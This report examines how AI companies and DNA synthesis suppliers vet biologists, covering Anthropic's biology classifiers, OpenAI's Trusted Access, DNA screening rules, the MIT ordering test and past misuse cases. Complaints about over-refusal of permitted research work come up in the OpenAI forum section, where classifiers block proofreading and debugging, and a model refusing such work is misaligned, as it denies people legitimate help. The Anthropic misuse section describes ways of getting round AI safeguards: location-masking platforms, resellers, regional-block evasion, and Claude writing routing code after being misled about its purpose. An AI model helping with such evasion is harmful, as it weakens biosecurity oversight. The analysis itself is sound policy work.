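Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic redirected certain biology questions from Fable to a different model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this a fallback, and Opus 5 later became the fallback model for biology.

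*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Fable 5 could beat experts at some biology tasks. Anthropic's tests also suggested that the model could give a would-be bioweapon maker significant help that was not available anywhere else. The company therefore blocked almost all biology at launch and accepted many false alarms. It warned at the time that some users would find this frustrating and said it aimed to reduce the false alarms after launch.

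Classifiers, which are small AI systems that flag risky requests, trigger the fallback to a weaker model. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide from the consultancy IntuitionLabs, the user then sees a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The rest of the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Users can also choose to have the conversation pause instead of switching models.

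The classifiers also scan connected files, search results and the system's memory of earlier chats, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. A biologist who connects a folder of virology papers and asks for help with formatting might lose access to Fable because of the papers.

A weaker answer is usually better than a refusal, but it can complicate research because one analysis may combine work from two models with different abilities. IntuitionLabs advises laboratories to record which model answered each request and to repeat important analyses.

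### The 85% cut in August 2026

On 6 August Anthropic announced that it had changed the safeguards. According to Constantin, the company spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from restricted content. In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

That figure was Anthropic's answer to complaints about false alarms, but it includes every biology fallback, whether or not the block was a mistake. Most of the benefit went to people other than research biologists. Anthropic expected patients to get more help with lab results and symptoms, students with coursework, and doctors with clinical tasks. Fable continued to hand over requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design. Three weeks later, Anthropic confirmed that Fable models would keep blocking professional biology and drug development,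 and that biology and chemistry researchers would have to use Opus-class models for now.

IntuitionLabs also reports that fallbacks of all kinds, including those for cybersecurity, fell by about 67% on Claude.ai, the ordinary chat service, and by 55% on Cowork. They fell by only 17% on Claude Code, a programming tool, and 7% on the Claude Platform, where developers build their own software.

The mix of requests could explain the whole difference between products, so the difference doesn't show that the new classifier did little for biologists who write code. If biology fallbacks fell by 85% on every product and other fallbacks didn't change, biology must have caused about 79% of all fallbacks on Claude.ai before August, but only 8% on the Claude Platform.

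The overall false-alarm rate can be similarly misleading. According to IntuitionLabs, Anthropic put the rate at under 5% of sessions on average when Fable 5 launched. Because most sessions have nothing to do with biology, a virologist could have triggered the filter nearly every day while the average stayed low.

IntuitionLabs reports that SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, saw an unredacted version of Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks and 110 pages of further material. On SecureBio's own benchmark, Anthropic's safeguards refused 94.2% of hazardous prompts, so about 1 in 17 got through. This is a reasonable result for a filter, but the prompts that got through give Anthropic a reason to keep a record of what users ask as well. The result doesn't measure how well Anthropic vets people, which is a separate safeguard.

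### The Life Sciences Verification Program

On 27 August Anthropic announced that it was working with the US government on a programme to give life-science professionals access to Mythos-class models for research and development. It had already enrolled the first participants. This appears to be the scheme that Anthropic named the Life Sciences Verification Program (LSVP) in September. IntuitionLabs quotes Anthropic's description of it as an "invite-only beta" for "advanced life sciences researchers", with reduced biology safeguards.

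Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, only to a small set of vetted organisations. It has the same price per word of text as Fable 5.1, so a laboratory cannot get biology access simply by paying more. The vetted organisations still face some filtering, because Mythos 5.1 runs classifiers for the same categories of harm as Fable. IntuitionLabs thinks the two models' classifiers differ in their thresholds.

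Much less is public about the evidence Anthropic wants from a biologist. IntuitionLabs noted in early September that the company had described the vetting only at a high level. Those descriptions leave it unclear whether an applicant needs approval from a biosafety committee. Anthropic does publish a detailed list of requirements for its Cyber Verification Program. Keeping the criteria vague makes it harder for an impostor to prepare a convincing application, but also for an honest laboratory to know whether it has any chance or what to prepare before applying.

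Anthropic could tie the length and breadth of access to the risk of the work. For example, it might give a whole team a standard grant that comes up for renewal every year, but limit a high-risk grant to one project and six months. It could also check whether people's use matches the purpose they declared, and alert an administrator at their institution to problems.

Such terms would come close to what Carter and Butchello, and Feldman and colleagues, recommend for the riskiest tools. The alert might be the most useful part, because an Anthropic employee could see that a request looks odd for the declared project, but a colleague in the user's building could ask about it in person.

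For some models, Anthropic already keeps the records that such a comparison would need. Anthropic's *API and data retention* guide says the company does not keep prompts and answers by default, but requires 30-day retention for what it calls Covered Models. IntuitionLabs lists Fable 5.1 among them and says Amazon's cloud service offers some customers an exemption until the end of 2026. A drug company may well dislike having data on unpublished molecules stored on someone else's servers for a month, but Anthropic could hardly look for suspicious patterns over several weeks without keeping the conversations.

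### What the US government does

Anthropic's August announcement describes a partnership with the US government but doesn't explain who does what. Officials might only advise on the rules, or they might help choose participants or search government records for warning signs. Universities and AI companies cannot see most of what a government knows about a person. The only check of government records in American biology is the FBI's, which covers the few scientists who handle the most dangerous pathogens. Searching those records for LSVP applicants would therefore add evidence that none of the other documents provide.

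It would probably also deter some foreign scientists. Carter and Butchello's interviewees gave the same warning about a government-run platform. Anthropic could reduce the problem by publishing what it shares with officials.

### Other checks on scientists at the two companies

Both companies also verify scientists for reasons largely unrelated to safety, mainly to decide who gets a discount. In August Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. Applicants must lead a research group at an academic or non-profit institution and complete a verification form. Once approved, they can add the rest of their laboratory. Passing this check does not unlock Fable for biology. Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)*, an app for researchers, also keeps the underlying models' safeguards and refers vetted organisations to the trusted-access programmes.

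OpenAI has a stricter test for *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, a free plan. Applicants must be faculty members or postdoctoral researchers at an eligible institution, and must have published relevant work in the past three years. The requirements OpenAI lists for Trusted Access for Biology Research do not include publications, probably because that programme assesses organisations while the academic plan assesses individuals. Still, OpenAI already has a process for confirming that a particular person is an active researcher, and could use it for biology.

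Anthropic has made some smaller exceptions through its grants. It invited applications for research on rare diseases until 2 August 2026, and told applicants that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. Applications to its wider AI for Science programme, which gives researchers free credits, undergo a biosecurity assessment. In these cases Anthropic has a description of the research before it decides, so it can judge the specific project instead of relying on the applicant's job title.

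### Who is shut out

The loudest complaints about OpenAI come from scientists with individual subscriptions. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a self-described virologist in Taiwan reports that ChatGPT blocked a question about whether the acidity inside cells changes while an enterovirus replicates. The virologist's university has no institutional account and no budget for one, according to the post. An immunology student in the United States, whose department pays for a personal account, describes being "limited for half of my work" and asks why individuals cannot apply.

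Other people in the discussion had trouble with more routine work. One left Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running overnight before a deadline, and it stopped with a message about Trusted Access. Another had trouble getting a finished manuscript checked for spelling. A diabetes researcher complained that the system paused for extra checks on every turn and sometimes blocked harmless requests.

csernab, in *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, reports similar blocks on debugging code and summarising results, which had become more frequent since the release of GPT-5.6. The post adds that Trusted Access seemed to be available only in the United States, or hard for individuals to obtain. The replies recommended the application form, which is for organisations.

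These anecdotes come from people who were annoyed enough to write, so they don't show how common the problem is. Readers also can't confirm that the self-described virologist is one, and OpenAI has the same difficulty. But the complaints are specific, and the same obstacles keep coming up.

The form allows for a missing account, so the main obstacle for the scientist in Taiwan may be getting a signature on behalf of the whole university. The signer must have the authority to do this and must first obtain all internal approvals. That person also accepts the duty to cover OpenAI's costs and confirms that the university has controls against insiders. A professor normally can't agree to this alone, and a doctoral student certainly can't. The university's lawyers would have to read the contract for perhaps one or two users, and many would reasonably put other work first.

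The immunology student proposes checking individuals every year instead, using a background check, proof of working in biology such as a transcript or grant number, an automatic search for publications, and a questionnaire. The student admits that background checks would be easiest for US citizens. The proposal would give access to many of the people OpenAI now excludes, but it would lose the employer's oversight, which is the best chance of noticing a real biologist with bad intentions.

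That trade seems acceptable for ordinary dual-use questions on a mainline model, as long as the most dangerous topics stay blocked. It would be a bad trade for GPT-Rosalind or Mythos. OpenAI could also ask individuals to name a colleague or head of department it can call, which is a much lighter requirement than a contract.

Several of the complaints, however, concern requests that should not require vetting, such as proofreading a manuscript or answering a question about acidity in infected cells. A more accurate filter would help those users more than an easier application form would, and it would spare OpenAI the work of vetting them. Anthropic's change in August helped patients and students in this way. Neither company has yet done much for working virologists, whose questions can reasonably be flagged and who often have no employer willing to sign.

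### The missing acceptance and misuse figures

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many biologists have applied for access, been refused it, or lost it for misuse. Anthropic's August announcement mentions its first participants without giving a number.

The companies could measure some of this without waiting for an attack. They could hire people to apply with invented laboratories and borrowed publication records, much as Findley and colleagues approached banks with shell companies, and count how many get access. They could also follow up a sample of refused applicants to see how many were real scientists. Together, the two results would give a rough likelihood ratio.

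A clean record among the people already admitted would be much weaker evidence that the check works. If 1 applicant in 10,000 is malicious, as in the invented example for biology, a programme with 300 participants has only about a 3% chance of containing an attacker even if the company admits everyone who applies. The programme could therefore run for years without an incident even if its check were useless.

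## Customer checks by DNA synthesis companies

Companies that make DNA to order have been deciding which biologists to trust since the early 2000s. A customer sends a genetic sequence as text, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Most orders are for ordinary research, but some sequences could help someone produce a toxin or rebuild a virus. The companies' customer checks are the longest-running test of whether a seller can recognise a legitimate biologist remotely. Outsiders have also tried to fool these companies with fake customers, which nobody appears to have done with the biology programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic.

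The checks began as a voluntary response to alarming demonstrations, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In 2002 scientists in New York State made working poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Four years later a reporter for *The Guardian* invented a company and had a short piece of the smallpox virus's genome sent to a house in London. The reporter wrote that many suppliers screened their orders only sometimes or not at all. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members follow a shared screening protocol, and the US health department published its first guidance a year later.

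### How the two checks fit together

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, points out in *How to secure the DNA supply chain* that a company learns from an order both what someone wants and who wants it. Software compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Specialists call a worrying match a "sequence of concern". The company checks the customer separately.

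DNA synthesis companies do a basic check on every customer and a more thorough one on those who order a sequence of concern. This saves a great deal of work, since most customers never order such a sequence. But if the screening software misses a dangerous sequence, the company has no reason to start the more thorough check.

AI has made such misses more likely. In October 2025 a team that included scientists from Microsoft and several DNA companies showed that AI-designed proteins could get past some screening tools, according to Epstein and colleagues. The team also helped write a software patch, after which the tools missed 3% of the malicious orders. A customer check that didn't depend on a match would help catch the rest.

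### Four steps of a customer check

The first step is to verify the customer's identity. Under the IGSC's original protocol, members ask for a delivery address, an institution, a country, a phone number and an email address, and they compare the customer's name with government lists. Since 2010, US guidance has recommended verifying every customer's identity. British guidance from 2024 recommends the same, and adds that suppliers should ask customers to update their details every 18 months.

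Suppliers also check the customer's affiliation. Under the 2017 version of the protocol, IGSC members supply sequences from regulated pathogens only to government laboratories, universities, non-profit institutes and companies "demonstrably engaged in legitimate research". The US guidance of 2010 allowed people with no institution or publications to give references instead. It also distinguished the customer from the "principal user", because a university's purchasing office may place an order for a scientist who never contacts the supplier. Under the guidance, the supplier should look into both if something looks wrong.

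For regulated sequences, the company also asks about the intended use. The IGSC's 2024 protocol suggests considering whether the customer seems knowledgeable and consistent, and notes that the supplier needs enough expertise to understand the answer. A companion guide to the US guidance lists warning signs, such as a project that doesn't fit the customer's job title. The international standard for synthetic genes, ISO 20688-2, requires suppliers to identify customers and make sure the order fits what they know about the customer. These questions would expose someone pretending to have expertise, but they wouldn't identify a trained virologist with bad intentions.

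The last step is to follow up on orders that the software flags. An expert at an IGSC company accepts the order, accepts it subject to more checks on the customer, or rejects it. The US guidance advises suppliers to call the biosafety officer at the customer's institution to confirm that the research needs the material, and to contact a specialist at the nearest FBI office if doubts remain. IGSC members keep their screening records for at least eight years.

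Commenters on the 2010 guidance proposed a list of approved customers, which would have spared companies much of this checking. The government judged the list impractical because suppliers would have to share their customer lists and update them constantly. Each company therefore has to assess the same scientists separately. In Senate testimony, Esvelt (2024), a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said that companies don't want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorised people, "but there's no one to tell them which researchers and projects are legitimate".

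### The rules in late 2026

For most of this period, no US law required any of these checks. A 2024 federal framework would have required federally funded researchers, from April 2025, to buy only from suppliers that declared they followed it. In May 2025, an executive order cancelled the framework and gave officials until August to replace it. They missed the deadline by 15 months. In the meantime, some scientists could not tell which guidance applied, according to Epstein and colleagues.

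The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

- screen every order above a short minimum length with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
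- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

The policy phases in these duties and takes full effect in October 2027. NIST will write the standards for screening and verification, and will send test orders to suppliers instead of relying on their declarations. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a reason to watch what their staff order.

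The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI thinks suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may well screen everyone, but that those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. An attacker without a federal grant could choose one of those suppliers. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would close this gap by requiring every company that sells synthetic DNA in the United States to screen orders and verify customers who want sequences of concern. NTI wants Congress to merge the bipartisan bills now before both chambers into a single bill that does the same.

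Biosecurity specialists were fairly positive about the policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But Endy doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and that there are other ways to make a dangerous pathogen.

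The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, still under consideration in June 2026, would make screening and customer checks a legal duty rather than a condition of funding. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty because foreign suppliers want access to the US market.

### The MIT test

*Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026) describes the best-known test of the industry. The three MIT researchers placed their orders in autumn 2023 and first reported the test in 2024. With the knowledge of law enforcement, they asked 38 suppliers for DNA related to the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, and in many cases also for DNA related to ricin, a plant toxin. They disguised the orders, but screening that followed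 the US guidance of the time should have detected them. Of the 38 companies, 36 sent DNA, all of which was legal to sell.

The buyer should have looked odd to the companies, because the researchers used a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology and gave the office address and contact details of a non-profit that had no laboratory. Only one of the 36 companies asked for confirmation from a third party. It asked for this from a biosafety officer because it had noticed the ricin DNA, but it sent the influenza DNA without comment.

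Edison and colleagues acknowledge that, for most of the companies, they could not tell whether the software had missed the sequences or the staff had recognised them and chosen not to ask, so 36 out of 38 is not the failure rate of customer checks. Several IGSC members later told Edison's team that they had spotted the sequences but shipped the orders because the contents were legal and harmless on their own. Those companies had the information that should trigger the heavier check but didn't use it, for commercial reasons.

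A smaller follow-up gives clearer evidence about customer checks. Several weeks after law enforcement was due to have spoken to the suppliers, the researchers ordered again from eight American firms outside the IGSC, this time without disguising their orders. All eight shipped influenza DNA, and none verified the buyer's identity, asked for authorisation or reported the order. The guidance recommends an identity check on every order, so these failures can't be blamed entirely on the software. But eight firms outside the main industry body don't represent the whole market, and neither test included Chinese suppliers, which have an estimated 40% of it.

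The IGSC called the original study misleading. Epstein and colleagues count 12 IGSC members among the companies. They report that the consortium replied that the suppliers knew the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. This account is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of the customer as an unknown person at a desk-based non-profit.

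If the researchers are right, the test shows that a stranger with no visible credentials could buy the material almost anywhere. If the IGSC is right, the buyer was closer to a real MIT customer, and the high acceptance rate is less shocking. Even then, companies would have filled an order from someone using a false name because they trusted MIT's reputation. This is a familiar weakness of relying on institutions, and a phone call to MIT's biosafety office might have exposed the false name.

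The test also had no honest customers for comparison. If nearly all honest customers get their DNA, the likelihood ratio for this impostor would be about 0.95, so the checks would barely distinguish the two. A better experiment would send the same order from several kinds of customer and see whether suppliers treat them differently. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium planned a similar experiment for 2024 and 2025. Its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* proposed varying both the customer's attributes and the riskiness of the sequence. No results appear to be public.

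### Cost, delay and uneven practice

Suppliers describe their own practice as stricter than the MIT test suggests. Kane and Parker interviewed 18 companies for a 2024 study, which Epstein and colleagues summarise. The companies said they treated every purchase as potentially dangerous until screening showed otherwise. But they used different methods and monitored and evaluated them differently, which Kane and Parker blamed on the lack of standardised oversight.

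Much of the expense of screening comes from paying experts to follow up alarms. When the US government asked for comments in 2020, respondents said that screening was taking up a growing share of the cost of an order, because the price of DNA kept falling while the cost of the experts did not. In 2009, two large suppliers tried to replace human reviewers with software that compared orders with a fixed list of worrying sequences. This was faster and cheaper, but critics argued that it was less effective than what many firms already did, and the two companies soon dropped the idea.

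Delay may be a bigger obstacle than the direct cost. Edison and colleagues report that good screening software adds negligible time and raises very few false alarms. Waiting for a biosafety officer to confirm a project takes longer, and several suppliers told Edison and colleagues that customers would go to a less careful competitor. This is the strongest argument for a legal requirement, because no supplier could then win business by skipping the confirmation. Experience in France gives some support for this. After publicity in 2024 about French rules on certain DNA sequences, Edison and colleagues saw more suppliers to French researchers adopt screening tools, including firms that had earlier declined free ones.

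Mandatory screening may be worth the money. In *Competitive Compliance*, Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026) cite a British estimate of about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and expect something similar in the United States. Such estimates depend heavily on how likely an attack is, which nobody knows well. The British estimate also covers screening in general, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from checking customers. Epstein and colleagues note that some specialists regard the requirements as largely for show, because institutions already supervise most of the laboratories that use synthetic DNA.

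The new policy will move some of the work to those institutions. Esvelt expects it to create an enormous workload for biosafety officers, according to 王. An AI company that wants to confirm a biologist's project would call the same officers, who may have even less time to help after October 2027.

Regulators and funders may also focus on improving the part that is easier to measure. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, published targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. It sets no matching target for how many false customers suppliers should catch. NIST could fill that gap by sending some of its test orders from invented laboratories.

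### What carries over to AI access

AI companies can learn from the MIT test that a written procedure does little good if following it loses sales. If one chatbot questions a biologist too closely, the biologist can switch to another, much as a DNA customer can change suppliers.

AI companies handle far more requests than DNA companies do. As an invented example, suppose each flagged case takes a reviewer half an hour. A DNA company with 20 flagged orders a day would need ten hours of review, which two people could manage. An AI company with 100,000 flagged requests a day would need 50,000 hours, or more than 6,000 full-time reviewers. A DNA company can check the customer again with every order, but the AI company has to vet each user once and leave most later requests to software, so a mistake in the initial vetting can affect thousands of answers.

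A DNA supplier can also compare the delivery address with the locations of the institution's laboratories. Someone who has stolen a professor's password still has to collect the package, whereas an AI answer appears on whatever screen the user has logged in from. The address only helps if the supplier checks it, though, and in the MIT test nearly every company accepted the address of an office with no laboratory.

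DNA companies also have more time to check customers, because making and shipping a gene usually takes days. Staff can telephone a biosafety officer while production goes ahead and hold the package if the answer is unsatisfactory. Chatbot users expect a reply within seconds. An AI company could still delay the riskiest answers by a day, which a scientist who plans experiments weeks ahead might accept, but someone debugging code would not.

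The closest parallel to AI access is probably the benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA in the customer's laboratory. The manufacturer checks the buyer once, but anyone with access to the machine can then use it, and there is no shipment to intercept. The new US policy requires these machines to run only jobs that verified screening software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. AI companies do something similar when they filter the requests of users they have already vetted. According to 王, Gronvall worries about the many older machines already in laboratories, because the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back but doesn't require it. Openly released AI models pose a similar problem, since their developers can't recall them.

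AI companies have one advantage over DNA synthesis companies, because they can monitor a user's questions for weeks. A DNA company sees only a list of sequences and perhaps a short description of the project.

Edison and colleagues also propose a credential that could work in both industries. A researcher would register the regulated sequences they need on a government website, describe the project or attach an approval from their institution, and receive a digital certificate. Suppliers could verify it instantly, removing the delay that drives customers away. SecureDNA, a free screening system that Esvelt helped found, already has a working version, so the proposal is not disinterested. It still seems a good idea, because an AI company could accept the same certificate as evidence of a real project, and the government would finally tell sellers which researchers are legitimate.

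### A second checkpoint after the AI's advice

A person who gets dangerous advice from an AI still has to turn it into something physical. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) finds that AI has so far helped people more with digital tasks than with laboratory work, where practical skill remains a substantial barrier. The review also describes DNA synthesis as a critical control point between a design on a computer and a molecule in a laboratory. A company that sells DNA could therefore stop someone whom an AI company had wrongly trusted.

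How much this helps depends on how many impostors the DNA companies stop. Suppose an AI company admits 30% of impostors. If DNA companies then stopped half of those, 15% of all impostors would get both the advice and the material. If DNA companies instead filled 36 of every 38 orders, as in the MIT test, about 28% would get both.

A stolen university account might also get past both checks, and AI can weaken the second directly. Chan and colleagues describe a benchmark on which every AI agent tested did better than the median human expert at tasks that included evading DNA screening. This is a good reason for AI companies to refuse to help even verified biologists evade screening, as *BioTIER* recommends.

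Edison and colleagues warn that some developers of biological AI tools explicitly assume that better DNA screening will be in place by the time their tools become dangerous. That assumption is premature even for federally funded laboratories until the new American rules take full effect in October 2027. For private buyers in the United States, better screening depends on a law Congress hasn't passed.

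## Biologists with real or forged credentials whose work caused alarm

In 1995 a white supremacist in Ohio bought plague bacteria using the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. The FBI concluded that a government scientist sent the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. In 2026 Anthropic banned Claude accounts that working scientists had used for biology it considered potentially dangerous. A call to the stated employer would have exposed the man in Ohio, but it would have confirmed the government scientist's job and probably those of the scientists using Claude.

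### Plague bacteria by post

Larry Wayne Harris was a microbiologist and a former member of the Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group. He ordered plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection in Maryland, the world's largest repository of microorganisms. According to The Washington Post's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*, he said he was doing research for a book, which was about biological warfare.

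The repository filled the order. A telephone operator there alerted the authorities, and police seized the bacteria while they were still freeze-dried and harmless, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Man Arrested Buying Bacteria Through Mail*. The police also found hand-grenade triggers and homemade explosive devices.

Harris had real scientific training but gave a false affiliation. Questions about his knowledge would probably not have exposed him, since he could discuss bacteria as well as many honest customers. The supplier needed to look up the laboratory independently and phone it. Few DNA companies did even that in the MIT test almost 30 years later.

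When Harris bought the plague bacteria in 1995, the United States had no licensing or registration requirements for people who transferred dangerous microbes within the country, and nobody had to report a transfer, according to the National Select Agent Registry's *About Us* page. Prosecutors first charged Harris with receiving stolen property. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud. The judge gave him 18 months' probation and ordered him to stop saying he worked for the CIA.

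Congress responded in 1996 with a law requiring the health department to regulate transfers of the most dangerous agents. *Clinical specimens exempt from CDC regs*, a news article from the time, reported that Harris's forged letterhead had prompted the proposed rule, under which any laboratory requesting such an agent would have to register with the government. The rule took effect in April 1997.

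Registration made a forged letterhead much less useful, because a supplier could now rely on a government list instead of a document from the customer. But the rule covered only transfers, and a scientist who already had access to anthrax at work did not need to order any. A few years later, the chairman of a U.S. House subcommittee still complained at a hearing of "inadequate controls on who can possess these deadly agents".

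### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 someone sent letters containing anthrax to news organisations and politicians. The attacks made 22 people ill, five of whom died, and decontaminating the exposed offices cost more than $23 million, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*.

The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist, was responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters. He had spent many years at the US Army's infectious-disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, where he worked on anthrax vaccines and held a security clearance. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence.

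Some doubt remains about Ivins's guilt. In 2011 a National Academies committee reviewed the scientific part of the investigation and found that the science alone was not enough to determine where the anthrax came from. The genetic evidence was consistent with the spores coming from a flask in Ivins's care but did not prove it. The committee did not assess the FBI's other evidence, such as Ivins's unusual late hours in the laboratory, and took no position on his guilt.

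If the FBI was right that Ivins carried out the anthrax attacks, the attacker's credentials were all genuine. Ivins worked at Fort Detrick, had published research and had an approved reason to handle anthrax. A supplier or an AI company that called Fort Detrick would have confirmed that he was who he said he was. Asking for more documents would not have helped, because he could have produced them all.

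Congress tightened the law in 2001 and 2002. From February 2003, the rules covered who could possess and use dangerous agents, as well as who could transfer them. Individual scientists also had to pass an FBI security risk assessment, which checks for things such as criminal convictions. Ivins had no convictions, and he kept working at Fort Detrick for years after the assessments began.

A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists, whom a federal judge had allowed to read his medical records, reported in 2011 that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from a clearance, and that the Army could have learned of this history if anyone had followed it up. The panel was working after the FBI had named him as the culprit, which made the warning signs easier to pick out. But its conclusion suggests that the missing check was on his behaviour and state of mind, and that only his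 employer could have done it.

President Bush ordered a review of laboratory biosecurity in January 2009, and President Obama ordered officials in 2010 to sort the listed agents by risk. A rule of October 2012 created a top category, Tier 1, for the agents that pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, and set standards for physical and computer security. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents must also assess people's suitability before giving them access, keep assessing it afterwards, and give staff a way to report worrying behaviour, whether a colleague's or their own.

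These checks could plausibly have caught Ivins, if his colleagues had spoken up and his managers had acted. They can also hurt innocent people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that among 10,000 laboratory scientists one is dangerous and 1,000 have some history of mental illness. Barring everyone with such a history would remove 1,000 scientists to stop, at best, one. It would also give the rest a good reason to avoid psychiatrists. Assessing suitability requires judging the particular person, which an AI company can't do from a passport and a list of papers. The company can only ask whether the employer does so, as OpenAI partly does in its contract terms on insider threats.

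### Five research projects on Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, describes five cases of scientists who had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic did not name the scientists, their institutions or their countries. It described the users as working scientists and did not claim that they intended harm.

| Subject | Institution or sponsor | How the user hid | What Claude did |
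|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Military research institute | Platform that disguised its customers' location | Filter blocked the original requests |
| Bird flu | Unnamed, but credible | US server and an anonymous email account | Only the weakest models helped |
| Pox viruses | State-linked disease laboratory | Reseller's account with a random email address | Drafted a whole grant application |
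| Venoms | State-supported programme | Evaded the regional block | Helped largely unimpeded |
| Toxins | National research programme | Evaded the regional block and kept some names vague in reports | Helped largely unimpeded |

None of the five cases involved a Fable or Mythos model. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but because of the filter on the stronger models, could use only Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged these two models' help to be mostly clerical.

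The pox case is more worrying because Opus 5 drafted the whole grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The filter allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Since Opus 5 is also Fable's fallback for virology, a scientist whose request Fable refuses may still get quite a lot of help.

Anthropic says it caught the chikungunya project after its filter blocked a request for help with a grant application in May 2026. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians but placed the work at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform sent their requests through American servers and used a service that kept no record of the content.

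Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator returned within days. The platform then routed biology questions to more permissive models. Its developers wrote a test that failed if a forbidden question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code after being told that its purpose was to reduce unnecessary refusals. Meanwhile, the platform's customers kept reaching Claude through partners that stored no conversations. This is a good argument for the 30-day retention that Anthropic requires for its strongest models.

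The account in the pox case belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. An identity check at sign-up might not have stopped this, since a reseller can pay someone with a genuine passport to pass it. The volume of messages is a better clue, because no single scientist writes that much. Anthropic also traced the reseller's logins to servers that a banned network of accounts had used.

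In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. Its filter had not flagged most of the biology, as Anthropic intended, because the filter's purpose is to keep known weapons from novices.

### Had Anthropic vetted any of them?

Anthropic does not say outright whether any of these users had passed a credential check, but it is very unlikely that any had. Anthropic knew of four of the five cases by May and did not announce the first participants in its life-science programme until late August. None of the five cases involved the Mythos-class models that the programme unlocks. The users also took steps to hide where they were, which they would have had little reason to do if they had already proved their identity to Anthropic.

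These cases illustrate who might want to get through vetting, but they are not evidence that vetting failed. Most of the scientists seem to have had what a reviewer looks for, such as affiliation with a real institution and state support for the research. The pox application described access to high-containment facilities. Several of these scientists could probably have met even the NTI framework's strictest requirements without lying.

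Anthropic's regional rule would have kept them out because of their country. The rule is crude, because it treats everyone in a country alike. When the company searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions", it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It has not said how many had notable potential for misuse.

Anthropic concludes from the five cases that it can safely offer its strongest biology capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. It argues that a filter cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical work, and the venom and toxin projects support that. A credential doesn't identify intent either, but vetting would at least give Anthropic a named person, a declared project and a record to compare them with.

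### Weapons research or ordinary virology

Specialists disagree about what Anthropic found. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biological defence, reviewed the findings before publication and called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw in them real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to improve their chances of making harmful pathogens.

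Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, but that such research at a military institution was concerning.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thinks Weber's description goes well beyond the evidence. He told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that the pathogens were all current threats to public health somewhere, so studying them was not suspicious in itself. He also pointed out that the US military pays for infectious disease research to protect its troops. Another expert, who asked Gounder for anonymity, said the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers wanting the same help as their American and European colleagues.

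The use of false locations is weak evidence of weapons work, because anyone in a blocked country has to hide their location to use Claude, whether they are making a vaccine or a weapon. Koblentz accepted that secrecy can indicate a weapons programme but thought it would be a leap to infer one here.

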